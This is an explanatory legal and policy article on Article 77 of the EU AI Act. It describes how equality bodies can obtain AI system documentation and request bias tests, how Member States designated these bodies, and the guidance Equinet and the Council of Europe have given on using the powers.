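# Equinet and Article 77 of the EU AI Act: equality bodies as fundamental rights authorities

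## What equality bodies are and what Article 77 lets them do

An equality body is an independent public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps people who believe they have suffered discrimination. EU law requires at least one in each Member State. Some are separate institutions, while others are part of an ombudsman's office or a national human rights institution. Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, is their membership organisation.

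The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Article 77 gives national bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, the right to obtain information about AI systems and to ask for tests of some of them. Equinet lobbied over these powers while EU institutions negotiated the Act, and since 2024 it has worked with its members on using them. Equinet cannot use the powers itself because it is an association, not a national public body.

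The right matters because the outcome of a discrimination case tends to depend on who has the evidence. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. The employer has the scores, and the company that built the scoring tool may know how they were produced.

### The ordinary powers of an equality body

For two decades EU law required Member States to set up equality bodies but left most of the detail to them. As a result, according to the recitals of the Council of the EU's *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* (2024), the bodies' mandates, resources and powers differ significantly between countries, and so does protection against discrimination. That directive now sets minimum standards for equality bodies dealing with discrimination based on race, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and with sex discrimination in social security and in goods and services. Directive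 2024/1500, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on standards for equality bodies* (2024), sets them for equal treatment of women and men at work. The articles of these two Standards Directives have the same content, as Capellà i Ricart notes in *Equality insights in the development of fairer high-risk AI systems* (2025). Member States had until 19 June 2026 to write both directives into national law.

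Under the directives, an equality body takes no instructions from government or anyone else, and manages its own money and staff. It must be able to receive complaints free of charge, explain the legal position, and offer access to mediation or another way to settle out of court. It assesses cases in a reasoned opinion or a binding decision, depending on national law. It can also go to court in at least one of three ways: on behalf of victims, in support of them, or in its own name. Capellà i Ricart cites a Commission staff paper that describes bringing cases in the body's own name as particularly useful against discrimination by AI, because individuals find it so hard to gather proof.

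Article 8 of the directives requires Member States to let equality bodies inquire into possible breaches of equal treatment, and to give them "effective rights to access information and documents" where they need these to decide if someone has suffered discrimination. A Member State may instead give the inquiry power to another competent body, which must then share its results with the equality body on request. It may also bar inquiries while the same case is before a court. Equality bodies' existing powers also vary by country. In Capellà i Ricart's comparison, the French Defender of Rights can demand documents and carry out checks on site, while the German federal commissioner's right to information covers federal ministries and other federal public bodies.

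Article 8 does not restrict inquiries to particular kinds of AI, but money and skill limit them in practice. The Council of the EU wrote in recital 22 that equality bodies should have the staff and technology to assess automated systems, but the binding article on resources does not mention AI. The AI Act, by contrast, requires Member States to give their AI regulators permanent staff who understand the technology.

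### Who answers to whom under the AI Act

The Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. In recruitment, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer an employer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

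A market surveillance authority enforces the Act against both. It can demand a provider's documentation and the data sets behind a high-risk system and, if those prove insufficient, the source code. For systems that banks and other regulated financial institutions use, this authority is in principle the financial supervisor (Article 74(6), reproduced in Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou's commentary *Article 74*, 2024). The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines (Article 75, official version on EUR-Lex). An employer that buys such a system stays under its national authority, so one complaint about a recruitment tool can involve two supervisors.

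### Article 77, paragraph by paragraph

The current wording of Article 77 comes from the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the EU of 8 July 2026 that amended the AI Act. The *Article 77* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new text together.

Paragraph 1 allows national public authorities or bodies that supervise or enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights, "including the right to non-discrimination", to request and access any information or documentation that exists because of the Act. The paragraph does not restrict them to high-risk systems. They must receive the material electronically, in "accessible language and machine-readable format". The Act does not define accessible language. Presumably a body should be able to object both to a file in a language its staff cannot read and to one that only the provider's engineers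 could follow.

The main condition is that access must be "necessary for effectively fulfilling their mandates within the limits of their jurisdiction". What meets it depends on national law, and Article 77 creates no new mandate. Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, an Austrian government page that predates the amendment, describes the article as giving existing bodies an additional right to information, with no duty to use it. It gives the example of a consumer authority, which cannot use the right to act on labour law matters. Similarly, EU law on age discrimination covers employment but not lending, so an equality body whose national mandate goes no further than the directives could request documents about an age-biased hiring tool but not about an age-biased credit score.

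The request now goes to the market surveillance authority, which was not the case under the 2024 text. Recital 36 of the amendment makes this clear, although the new English sentence in the article is clumsy (it refers to information "created or maintained from" the authority). Under paragraph 1a, the authority must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or the deployer. It must act "without undue delay", but Article 77 sets no fixed deadline and no procedure for a body whose request goes unanswered. Limits elsewhere are firmer. An authority has seven days to take measures after it receives a serious-incident report, as the European Commission's *Article 73* page shows, and the AI Office has four months to answer a national authority that asks it to look into a company.

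The rules are less clear when the supervisor is the AI Office. The amendment gives the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and recital 33 also mentions responsibilities, which suggests that the Office must give Article 77 bodies the same access. But Article 75a(8) restricts the use of information that the Office collects under its own powers to "the purpose of this Regulation". A discrimination claim rests on other law, so a company could argue that its file should not be used in such a claim.

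Paragraph 1b obliges market surveillance authorities and equality bodies to cooperate closely and assist each other, including by exchanging information. A market surveillance authority can therefore also ask an equality body what it has learned from complaints, and the body will have to reconcile its answer with the confidentiality it has promised to complainants. The same paragraph protects the body's independence, which should give it some room to refuse.

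Under paragraph 2, each Member State had to identify its bodies by 2 November 2024, publish the list, send it to the Commission and the other Member States, and keep it up to date. An authority on the list is an Article 77 body.

Paragraph 3 gives equality bodies a second power, to request a test of an AI system. Unlike paragraph 1, it covers only high-risk systems. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, explain that the body must first have obtained documentation that is insufficient to establish whether someone has infringed EU fundamental rights law. The body then makes a "reasoned request" to the market surveillance authority, which must organise technical testing within a reasonable time and with the body's "close involvement". Equinet and others disagree over how much those two quoted phrases require. Paragraph 3 does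 not specify the kind of test. Because Article 77 does not refer to the Act's detailed rules on testing in real-world conditions, Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler conclude that a body may be able to ask for any type.

Article 77(4) places everything a body obtains under the confidentiality rules of Article 78, which protect intellectual property, among other things. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler expect these rules to hinder the sharing of findings with civil society organisations. The difficulty is greater for equality bodies because the Standards Directives require them to publish at least summaries of their important opinions and decisions. A body can presumably publish its conclusion that a tool disadvantages women, but Article 77 has no rule on how much of the provider's test report it may quote in support.

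According to recital 36 of the amendment, these rules do not affect any power a body has under national or other EU law to demand information directly from companies. An equality body with a strong Article 8 inquiry power can therefore request information from the employer and the market surveillance authority at the same time.

### What the authority must pass on, and what the body cannot do

Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler object that the Article 77 powers may go unused, because providers must give information to market surveillance authorities but owe nothing comparable to Article 77 bodies. A body that has never heard of an AI system can make little use of its right to request documents about it. Three other articles partly address this problem by requiring the market surveillance authority to contact the body first. Digital Austria summarises them as follows.

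- Article 73(7): the authority must inform Article 77 bodies of serious incidents involving high-risk systems.
- Article 79(2): when it identifies an AI system that poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the bodies concerned and cooperate with them.
- Article 82(1): when it finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act and still poses a risk, for example to fundamental rights, it must consult them.

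The third is probably the most valuable to an equality body, since a system can have all its paperwork in order and still disadvantage one group. But each duty applies only once the authority has received or found something, and bias in a shortlist rarely looks like an incident. The provider may not know about it, and the people affected usually can't see it. Complaints to equality bodies will probably remain the more common starting point.

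An Article 77 body cannot impose sanctions under the Act, such as fining a company, ordering changes to a system, or withdrawing one from the market. Article 77 also does not let it run the test alone or compel a provider to hand over documents. The market surveillance authority or the AI Office holds those powers. Any power an equality body has to impose measures, such as binding decisions in countries that provide for them, comes from equality law.

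### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a private logistics company uses software in 2028 to screen applicants for office jobs. The provider first placed the software on the market that spring, so all the Act's documentation duties apply to it. Over a year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software shortlists the 300 men (30%) and 180 women (18%) who score above a fixed threshold. A woman who missed the shortlist complains to the national equality body, and the works council supplies the totals.

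With this many applicants, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If the tool treated men and women alike, a difference of 12 percentage points would be more than six standard errors from zero. With only 50 applicants of each sex, the same percentages (15 men and 9 women) would differ by about 1.4 standard errors, and the employer could plausibly attribute the difference to chance. But the totals do not establish the cause of the difference, since the men may have had more of the experience the jobs required.

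The body first checks its mandate. Sex discrimination in recruitment falls under EU employment law and within Directive 2024/1500, so the body has jurisdiction. It then asks the market surveillance authority for the system's logs and technical documentation, explaining that it cannot assess the complaint without knowing how the tool scores people. Its request highlights four points of Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. Capellà i Ricart considers these points especially useful for detecting discrimination: 2(b) on design choices, 2(d) on training data, 2(g) on validation and testing, and 3 on how the system functions and its limits. Point 2(g) expressly requires documentation of potentially discriminatory impacts.

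The authority has none of this on file and obtains it from the provider and the employer. The logistics company has no fundamental rights impact assessment to hand over, because Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The technical file may also lack detail, because small and medium-sized providers can use a simplified form.

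The provider tested the tool for bias by comparing its accuracy for men and women, and found no difference. But it measured accuracy as agreement with human recruiters' past decisions, and a tool can match those decisions equally well for both sexes while reproducing a preference for men. The file contains no shortlisting rates by sex and nothing on how the tool treats gaps in employment history. Because these omissions leave it unclear whether there was an infringement, the equality body can use Article 77(3).

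In its second letter, the body sets out the complaint, the figures, the documents it has read and the question that remains unanswered. It proposes running the 2,000 applications through the tool again with every employment gap filled in and nothing else changed. The authority organises the test, and the body's staff help to design it and interpret the output. The share of women shortlisted rises from 18% to 27%, and the share of men from 30% to 31%. The difference falls from 12 points to 4, so most of the original difference came from the tool marking down career breaks.

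This result is evidence, and discrimination law determines its legal effect. If a complainant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the other side. The Council of the EU expected the new inquiry powers to help equality bodies establish such facts. Here a court could presume indirect discrimination, because the apparently neutral criterion of unbroken employment puts women at a particular disadvantage, as more of them interrupt work to care for children. The employer can still win if it shows that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. If it cannot, the equality body can issue its opinion or decision, or take the case to court.

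The claim is against the employer, which used the tool and may never have known that it penalised career breaks. The provider answers to the market surveillance authority, but only if the test also points to a breach of the Act or a risk that the authority must deal with.

### When the powers apply

Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in Article 113 of the Act, and none of that article's exceptions covers it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It replaced the 2024 version of the request power six days before that version would have applied, so authorities were never able to use it.

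For sixteen months, equality bodies have a right of access to documents, but providers do not yet have to produce most of the ones worth requesting. The duties to draw up technical documentation, keep logs and assess the impact on fundamental rights are in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 but now apply only from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and of national authorities.

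In the meantime, an equality body can request material that the market surveillance authority produces or receives under the Act, such as complaints about an AI system or records of the authority's inquiries into prohibited practices. Most of these practices have been unlawful since 2 February 2025. The body can also request documents about the transparency duties for chatbots and synthetic content.

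The new Article 4a, which already applies, is a less obvious source of documentation. It lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if they record why this was strictly necessary. A company that has used it has created a document under the Act that may show which groups it was worried about. Some providers will also have prepared their technical files early, but it is debatable whether a file that no rule yet requires counts as documentation "pursuant to this Regulation".

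Tests are harder to obtain. Paragraph 3 covers high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, also do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Until then, a provider could object that its recruitment tool is not legally a high-risk system. For now, an equality body with an open complaint will do better using its inquiry powers under national law.

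Even after the later date, the rules do not cover every high-risk system. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Recital 39 extends the exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. If the provider in the example had sold its first copy in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it would not have been required to have technical documentation in 2028, even for copies it sold that year.

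## How equality bodies came to be designated

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, already contained both Article 77 powers, access to documents and the right to ask for a test. Equinet objected that equality bodies would have almost no other role, and published *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality*, a position paper with eight recommendations. It wanted AI regulators to be required to consult equality bodies whenever a case involved discrimination, and to investigate complaints that equality bodies lodged. Other recommendations included mandatory equality impact assessments throughout a system's life and secure funding for cooperation between authorities. Equinet warned that without a clearer division of labour, the Act would lead to confusion and duplicated work.

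### What Equinet asked for and what it got

By July 2023 the Council and the Parliament each had their own version of the Act and were negotiating a final text. Equinet now proposed line-by-line amendments. Article 77 was then numbered Article 64, and the table compares the wording at each stage.

| Point | Council and Parliament versions | Equinet, July 2023 | Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
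| Form of the documents | No requirement | "in accessible language and format" | Same words as Equinet |
| When a body may have access | When "necessary for the fulfilment of the competences under their mandate" | When "necessary for effectively fulfilling their mandate" | Same as Equinet, with "mandates" in the plural |
| Limit to the body's jurisdiction | Yes | Deleted | Yes |
| Express mention of non-discrimination | Council only | Yes | Yes |
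| When a body may request a test | Documents are insufficient | Documents are insufficient, "including insufficiently clear and accessible" | Documents are insufficient |
| Where the list appears | Parliament: on official websites, including one run by the Commission | Same as Parliament | "Publicly available", with no website specified |

The Act includes Equinet's phrases on accessible language and on fulfilling mandates almost word for word, and neither phrase was in the Council's or the Parliament's version. This is fairly good evidence that Equinet's lobbying worked, although another organisation may have suggested the same words.

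The change from "competences" to "mandates" is probably the more valuable one. Equinet's *Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All* pointed out in the same month that some Member States had never given their equality body the power to obtain information. Under the older wording, a provider could have argued that such a body had no competence to request documents and so gained nothing from the article.

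Equinet was less successful on testing. It argued that a long and complex technical file can hinder an equality body as much as an incomplete one, and it wanted unclear documents to be a ground for a test. An equality body can still argue that a file it cannot understand is "insufficient", but it will have to establish this in each case.

Equinet had mixed results elsewhere in the Act. It supported a Parliament amendment requiring regulators to inform equality bodies of risks to fundamental rights and cooperate with them, and Article 79 now requires this. The amendment would also have let equality bodies demand corrective action or a product recall, but that part failed, as did Equinet's proposal that equality bodies help train regulators' staff. Article 85 allows any natural or legal person, presumably including an equality body with legal personality, to complain to a market surveillance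 authority. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and Article 85 does not require it to consult the equality body about discrimination complaints.

In late 2023, as the negotiations neared their end, Equinet and the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which together represented more than 60 public authorities, issued a joint statement with seven requests. They asked for access to the technical documentation that the new AI Office would collect on general-purpose models. They also wanted their members to be able to complain to the AI Office and to national regulators in their own name, without an identifiable victim. They argued that people often do not know that an AI system has affected them. The request for the AI Office's documentation failed at that stage because the 2024 version of Article 77 covered only the high-risk uses in Annex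 III. The Act also did not give equality bodies an express right to complain to the Office.

The networks' other requests concerned the Act's wider rules. They opposed a filter that lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even if its use is on the high-risk list, but Article 6 kept the filter, with an exception for systems that profile people. They wanted all public and private deployers to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments with input from equality bodies, but Article 27 covers only some private companies and requires no such input. The Act bans some predictive policing and some uses of biometrics, but with more exceptions than the networks wanted.

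Overall, Equinet improved the wording of a power that the Commission had already offered, and gained few new ones.

### Who belongs on the list

The Act's first deadline for governments was 2 November 2024, when their lists of bodies under Article 77(2) were due. It was unclear which bodies belonged on the lists. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler describe two possible readings of "Union law protecting fundamental rights". The narrow reading covers only bodies that EU law requires, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. The broad reading, which they prefer, covers any public body that safeguards a right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as a consumer authority set up under national law. They expected governments to reach different conclusions, with some lists too long and others too short.

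In October 2024 the Commission's staff issued an interpretative note. *Αρχές για τα θεμελιώδη δικαιώματα άρθρου 77 του Κανονισμού για την ΤΝ* (Gyftokosta, 2025), a Greek-language study for the digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis, reprints it as an annex. Under the note's broad reading, the relevant law is all EU legislation that aims to protect Charter rights, together with the national acts that implement it. A body qualifies if it meets three conditions.

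- It is a public body governed by public law. A company's data protection officer does not qualify, nor does a private consumer advice centre.
- National law gives it a direct mandate in this field, derived from EU legislation. Merely having to respect fundamental rights, as every public authority does, is not enough.
- It supervises or enforces that law. Supervising means checking whether others comply, typically with investigative powers such as requests for information. Enforcing means taking measures such as sanctions or orders.

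An authority qualifies if it either supervises or enforces fundamental rights obligations. The note gives the example of an equality body that can investigate but cannot issue binding decisions. Equality bodies are also among the nine types of authority that the Commission's staff expected on the lists. Courts acting in their judicial capacity are excluded because they can already order the production of evidence.

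The third condition might exclude the weakest equality bodies, which can only advise victims and publish recommendations, because "mere advisory functions" are not supervision under the note. These bodies have the most to gain from Article 77 because they have no investigative powers of their own. The inquiry powers in the Standards Directives should make this problem rarer.

According to the note, the powers "stem directly from the AI Act" and need no national legislation. The structure of the article supports this view. Paragraph 1 grants access to every body that supervises or enforces the relevant law, and the list first appears in paragraph 2. On this reading, the list only records which bodies have the powers, so an equality body that its government left out can still use them.

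In practice, an unlisted body would have a harder time, because the market surveillance authority will probably consult the list first. The body would then have to persuade the authority, or eventually a court, that it meets the conditions. The note would help, but it is non-binding staff guidance, and the Commission was revising it in late 2025. It would be simpler to ask the government to correct the list. Digital Austria, for example, invites any organisation that believes it qualifies to send a short explanation and its legal basis.

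Article 77(2) makes listing authorities a duty ("shall identify"), and the note treats it as one. Gyftokosta calls it a choice for each Member State, since Italy and Hungary faced no penalty for missing the deadline. That may be true in practice, but the Commission could in principle take a government that ignored the duty to the EU's Court of Justice.

### What the Member States did

Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Several EU countries missed deadline to set up AI fundamental rights supervisors* that several governments were still late eleven days after the deadline. The Commission told Bertuzzi that more than half of the Member States had notified it and that internal procedures explained the delays. By 2 May 2025, Gyftokosta counted 210 authorities in 25 of the 27 Member States, with only Hungary and Italy missing. Data protection authorities were listed by 21 states, ombudsman institutions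 by 18 and equality bodies by 14.

All 27 member states had a list by 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act's implementation. Its national figures, most of them from the Commission's consolidated list, add up to 213 authorities. Hungary and Latvia have one each, while Belgium, Germany and Spain have 20 each. Gyftokosta had counted more than 20 in each of those last three countries, and PrivacyEngine's *AI Act Authority Tracker*, with data from mid-2025, shows 26 entries for Belgium and 22 for Spain. The total is approximate because the lists change and people count regional offices differently.

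Gyftokosta's figure of 14 probably understates how many states named their equality body. In countries such as Greece and Cyprus the equality body is the ombudsman, and a count by type would presumably put it in that category. A better estimate comes from matching the names in PrivacyEngine's tracker with the members that Equinet listed in its position paper, and using the Future of Life Institute's entries for Hungary and Latvia, where the tracker has errors or gaps. On that basis, 20 states named at least one equality body:

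Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden.

Five did not: Hungary, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain. Italy and Poland remain unclassified because neither source includes the names of their listed bodies. Spain's classification may have changed, since its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a revised list, *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, which includes regional consumer offices that were not on the earlier one.

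The note's conditions alone do not easily explain the omissions. Hungary listed only its data protection authority and left out the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, Equinet's Hungarian member. Slovakia listed its ombudsman but not the National Centre for Human Rights, which serves as its equality body. Luxembourg chose its media, data protection and labour authorities and left out the Centre for Equal Treatment.

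Portugal met the deadline and named 14 bodies, according to the government's *List of entities overseeing the protection of fundamental rights under Article 77*. They include the criminal investigation police, the national security office and the energy regulator, but none of Equinet's three Portuguese members and no data protection authority. The police are also likely to use high-risk AI, so Portugal has given a right of access to a body that other authorities may need to investigate.

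### Ireland, Cyprus, Austria and Italy

Ireland published its list on 31 October 2024, two days before the deadline. The Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU's AI Act* names the bodies on it, including the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, which is both the equality body and the national human rights institution. The commission will have difficulty finding the right counterpart, because Ireland has spread market surveillance over 15 existing bodies. One of these, the Data Protection Commission, is also on the Article 77 list. The interpretative note permits such double roles but calls for a clear separation of functions, so that an office keeps its inquiries under the AI Act distinct from those under data protection law.

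In Cyprus the equality body, the Commissioner for Administration and the Protection of Human Rights, has to deal with only one market surveillance authority under the Act, the Commissioner of Communications. Cyprus had three bodies on its list in mid-2025 and seven a year later, so at least one government has acted on the duty to keep the list up to date.

Three of the 19 bodies on Austria's list deal with equality: the Ombud for Equal Treatment, the Equal Treatment Commission and the Disability Ombudsman. In June 2026, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had each listed at least one equality body but still had no market surveillance authority. Requests for documents now go to that authority, so equality bodies in these six countries had a right to documents but no authority to send their requests to.

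Italy took the longest. Its national AI law entered into force in October 2025 and named the National Cybersecurity Agency as market surveillance authority. *Ensuring rights in the age of AI* (Sacchetto and Carrer, 2026) noted that the Article 77 list was still missing in January 2026. The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights organisation, recommended at the time that the list include UNAR, the national office against racial discrimination and Equinet's Italian member. By June 2026, five Italian authorities were on the Commission's consolidated list.

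In June 2026, the Italian government approved draft decrees to implement the AI law, one of which requires market surveillance authorities to coordinate with the Article 77 bodies. In an opinion of 29 July, the data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), said that it would have to be one of those bodies, which suggests that its place was not secure.

In *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act: Neglected Priorities?*, an opinion article for EU Law Live, Federica Paolucci criticised the process. Paolucci observed that the deadline attracted little comment and that some governments that met it may have disclosed only part of their lists. Italy missed the deadline, even though its parliament was working on a national AI law. No government appears to have replied in public. The closest thing to a reply is the Commission's earlier remark about internal procedures, which does little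 to explain a delay of more than a year.

### What a long list shows

A long list of designated authorities is weak evidence that a country protects fundamental rights well. Latvia's only entry, the Ombudsman, does more for equality law than Portugal's 14. Gyftokosta attributes the high numbers in Belgium, Germany and Spain to the division of power between national and regional government. Germany is the clearest example. Of its 20 bodies, 18 are data protection authorities, with at least one for each state and one for the federation, and only two deal mainly with discrimination.

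Some lists also include bodies that fit the note's conditions only loosely. Austria listed its office of metrology and surveying, and Belgium listed the ombudsman for rail passengers. Either may have some duty connected with a Charter right, but neither clearly has a direct mandate to supervise EU fundamental rights law. Listing them does little harm by itself, because a body can request only the documents it needs to carry out its existing mandate.

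The larger problem is coordination. The law firm CMS, in CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, counted 208 fundamental rights authorities and warned that each might interpret the Act in its own way. Gyftokosta shows how this could play out within one country. In April 2025 two Greek ministries announced AI tools to translate court documents, transcribe hearings and translate the testimony of foreign witnesses as they speak. Greece has four Article 77 bodies, and all of them could have a reason to look at these tools:

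- the data protection authority, at whether the recording of witnesses is lawful;
- the human rights commission, at the right to a fair trial;
- the Ombudsman, which is also the equality body, at equal access to justice;
- the communications privacy authority, at the confidentiality of what the system records.

All four bodies would need much the same technical file. Gyftokosta asks which should start, which ministry it should approach, who decides what rights are at stake, and how the bodies would share confidential findings. Article 77 does not cover these questions. It provides for no lead body and has no rule on cooperation between the bodies on a list, so four separate requests for the same file are quite possible.

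It is equally possible that nobody asks. Suppose the tool translates Arabic testimony less accurately than English. The human rights commission could leave this to the Ombudsman as a discrimination issue, and the Ombudsman could leave it to the commission as a fair trial issue. Neither would be breaking the Act, because listed bodies have a right to act but no duty to do so.

Duplication is easier to fix than inaction, because the market surveillance authority will see all the requests and can send the same file to every body entitled to it. If no body acts, the authority has no requests to alert it. In Greece, a short protocol agreed in advance among the four bodies, setting out who takes which kind of case, would probably be enough. In Austria, someone would first have to bring 19 bodies together, and Article 77 does not give anyone that job.

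## Equinet's guidance to its members and the dispute over how to read Article 77

An equality body on its country's list now has a right to see files that most of its lawyers would struggle to understand. Since 2024, Equinet has tried to help its members with this through a working group, a handbook and training.

### What Equinet has given its members

Valérie Fontaine of the French Defender of Rights moderates Equinet's AI Working Group, which consists of expert staff from equality bodies. The group's topics in 2024 included how equality bodies should implement the AI Act, according to Equinet's *Expert groups* page. Equinet's working groups normally meet only twice a year, so members also depend on its publications and training.

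The main publication is *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2024), a handbook by Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the University of Oxford. Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency financed it. Mittelstadt advises equality bodies to request the results of the provider's own bias tests and details of any corrections the provider made. These may be enough to establish a presumption of discrimination and shift the burden of proof.

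The body then has to check how the provider ran the tests, starting with which groups the provider compared. Suppose a bank's recruitment tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, but only 10 of the 100 Black women who applied. A test by sex shows no difference, although the tool shortlists 10% of Black women and 32% of other women. Mittelstadt suggests that the body ask the market surveillance authority for further tests if the provider's choice of groups could hide such a disparity, or if the provider reports too few measures of fairness.

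Whether a test finds bias also depends on the measure used. With "bias preserving" measures, past decisions count as correct, and the test is whether the tool reproduces them equally well for each group. "Bias transforming" measures compare outcomes, such as shortlisting rates. Mittelstadt considers bias preserving measures useful for detecting direct discrimination and bias transforming ones for indirect discrimination, which is more common with algorithms. In the earlier example of the logistics company, the provider's test found no problem because it used a bias preserving measure, agreement with recruiters' past decisions.

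Mittelstadt describes Article 79 as perhaps the strongest enforcement mechanism available to equality bodies. A body that finds very poor accuracy for one group can ask the authority to evaluate the system. The authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most if it finds a breach of the Act, but a tool can discriminate without breaching the Act.

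Parts of the handbook fit the amended Article 77 better than the 2024 text. Mittelstadt advised sending document requests to the market surveillance authority, which the 2024 text did not require but the amended text does. The handbook also lists the documentation of general-purpose AI models among the material available to equality bodies. This was optimistic when Article 77 covered only high-risk uses, but the amendment removed that limit. The handbook is less current on timing, since most of the files it explains are not compulsory until December 2027.

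Technical standards will determine much of what those files contain. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Equinet obtained liaison status on the responsible committee in 2023 and joined several of its working groups that December. Equinet's *2025 Work Plan* says it got involved because the committee's technical experts have no knowledge of equality law. Mittelstadt expects the standards to explain how to measure bias but not how much of it is illegal, so equality bodies will still have to make that judgement.

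The standards work was part of a project that a British research programme funded and Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham led. Under the same project, Equinet announced three two-hour webinars in 2025 for its AI Working Group and for civil society organisations. The programme included advice on how to approach a discrimination case and an update on the AI Office's work. For the same year, the work plan also promised:

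- a workshop on building a case about algorithmic discrimination, including how to shift the burden of proof;
- a seminar on AI and its effects on older and disabled people;
- a publication on how the AI Act fits together with EU equality law.

It is hard to tell how much of this Equinet delivered, because its public pages describe plans in more detail than results. It does not appear to have published a 2026 work plan, and there seems to be no public record of its meeting with the AI Office about Article 77. Its exchanges with ENNHRI are easier to trace, because the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) drew on them in a published letter about the interpretative note.

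### The Council of Europe guidelines

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published further practical advice in December 2025. *European policy guidelines on AI and algorithm-driven discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) concentrates on the public sector. Three Equinet members collaborated on it, namely Unia in Belgium, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman in Finland and the Commission for Citizenship and Gender Equality in Portugal. Milla Vidina, who coordinates Equinet's AI work, commented on the draft, and the guidelines cite Mittelstadt's handbook repeatedly. Because of these links, the guidelines do not independently confirm the handbook where the two agree.

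The guidelines first advise equality bodies to lobby for a place on the Article 77 list. This advice applies to the Portuguese partner, because its government left it off the list. Both Mittelstadt and the guidelines treat listing as a condition for using the powers. This reading is stricter than the 2024 interpretative note, which can be read as giving the powers to every body that meets the conditions.

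Shrishak and Pénicaud expect companies and public authorities to resist document requests, and recommend preparing legal arguments and test cases in advance. Their argument on trade secrets relies on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court held that a regulator or court, not the company, must weigh trade secrets against a person's right to an explanation. The case concerned data protection law, so an equality body would have to argue by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, since a company has the same interest in refusing in both situations.

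The guidelines advise equality bodies and the market surveillance authority to agree, before the first case arises, on who will carry out a test, what it will cover, how long is reasonable and how the equality body will be involved. This is probably the most useful recommendation, because it requires few resources and does not depend on new guidance from the Commission. The guidelines also recommend that authorities automatically notify equality bodies of incidents involving discrimination and consult them when in doubt. Shrishak and Pénicaud would accept false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, though a body with two or three people working on AI might disagree.

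It is also unclear whether equality bodies may see the non-public section of the EU database of high-risk systems, which lists systems for law enforcement, migration and border control. The guidelines suggest that equality bodies ask for the national laws implementing the Act to grant them access. In the public section, they can look for systems whose providers have declared them not to be high-risk, and ask the authority to check any doubtful ones.

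The project behind the guidelines has since produced a method for assessing individual cases. It helps caseworkers find out whether AI was involved, investigate its use and decide on a remedy. Equality bodies tested a draft in Brussels on 15 April 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *New tool to tackle algorithmic discrimination* (2026). The finished version is on the Council of Europe's *Upholding equality and non-discrimination by Equality bodies* page.

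### The revised interpretative note

A subgroup of the AI Board, in which Member States coordinate how they apply the Act, planned to discuss a revised draft of the Commission's 2024 note on 9 December 2025. The day before, IHREC sent its comments to the Irish enterprise ministry. IHREC's *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) criticises the draft but welcomes its broad view of which laws count and its support for joint investigations.

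The draft apparently required, or nearly required, a reasoned request for documents. IHREC, Equinet and ENNHRI objected that Article 77(1), as enacted in 2024, contained no such requirement. The wording supports them, because paragraph 3 expressly requires a "reasoned request" for a test. However, paragraph 1 supports the draft in one respect, because it gives access only when a body needs the documents for its mandate, and nobody can check this without some explanation. IHREC largely accepted this and asked only that authorities not refuse a request that gives minimal reasoning. A letter that identifies the complaint, the legal basis and the documents needed should satisfy both sides.

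The draft left out the phrase "accessible language and format". IHREC wanted the equality body to be able to choose between raw data and a version its lawyers can use, and to reject raw data if it had asked for the usable version. In the handbook, Mittelstadt also reads the phrase broadly, drawing on recital 72, which says that instructions for use should be understandable and contain examples. Mittelstadt concedes that the recital concerns a different kind of document.

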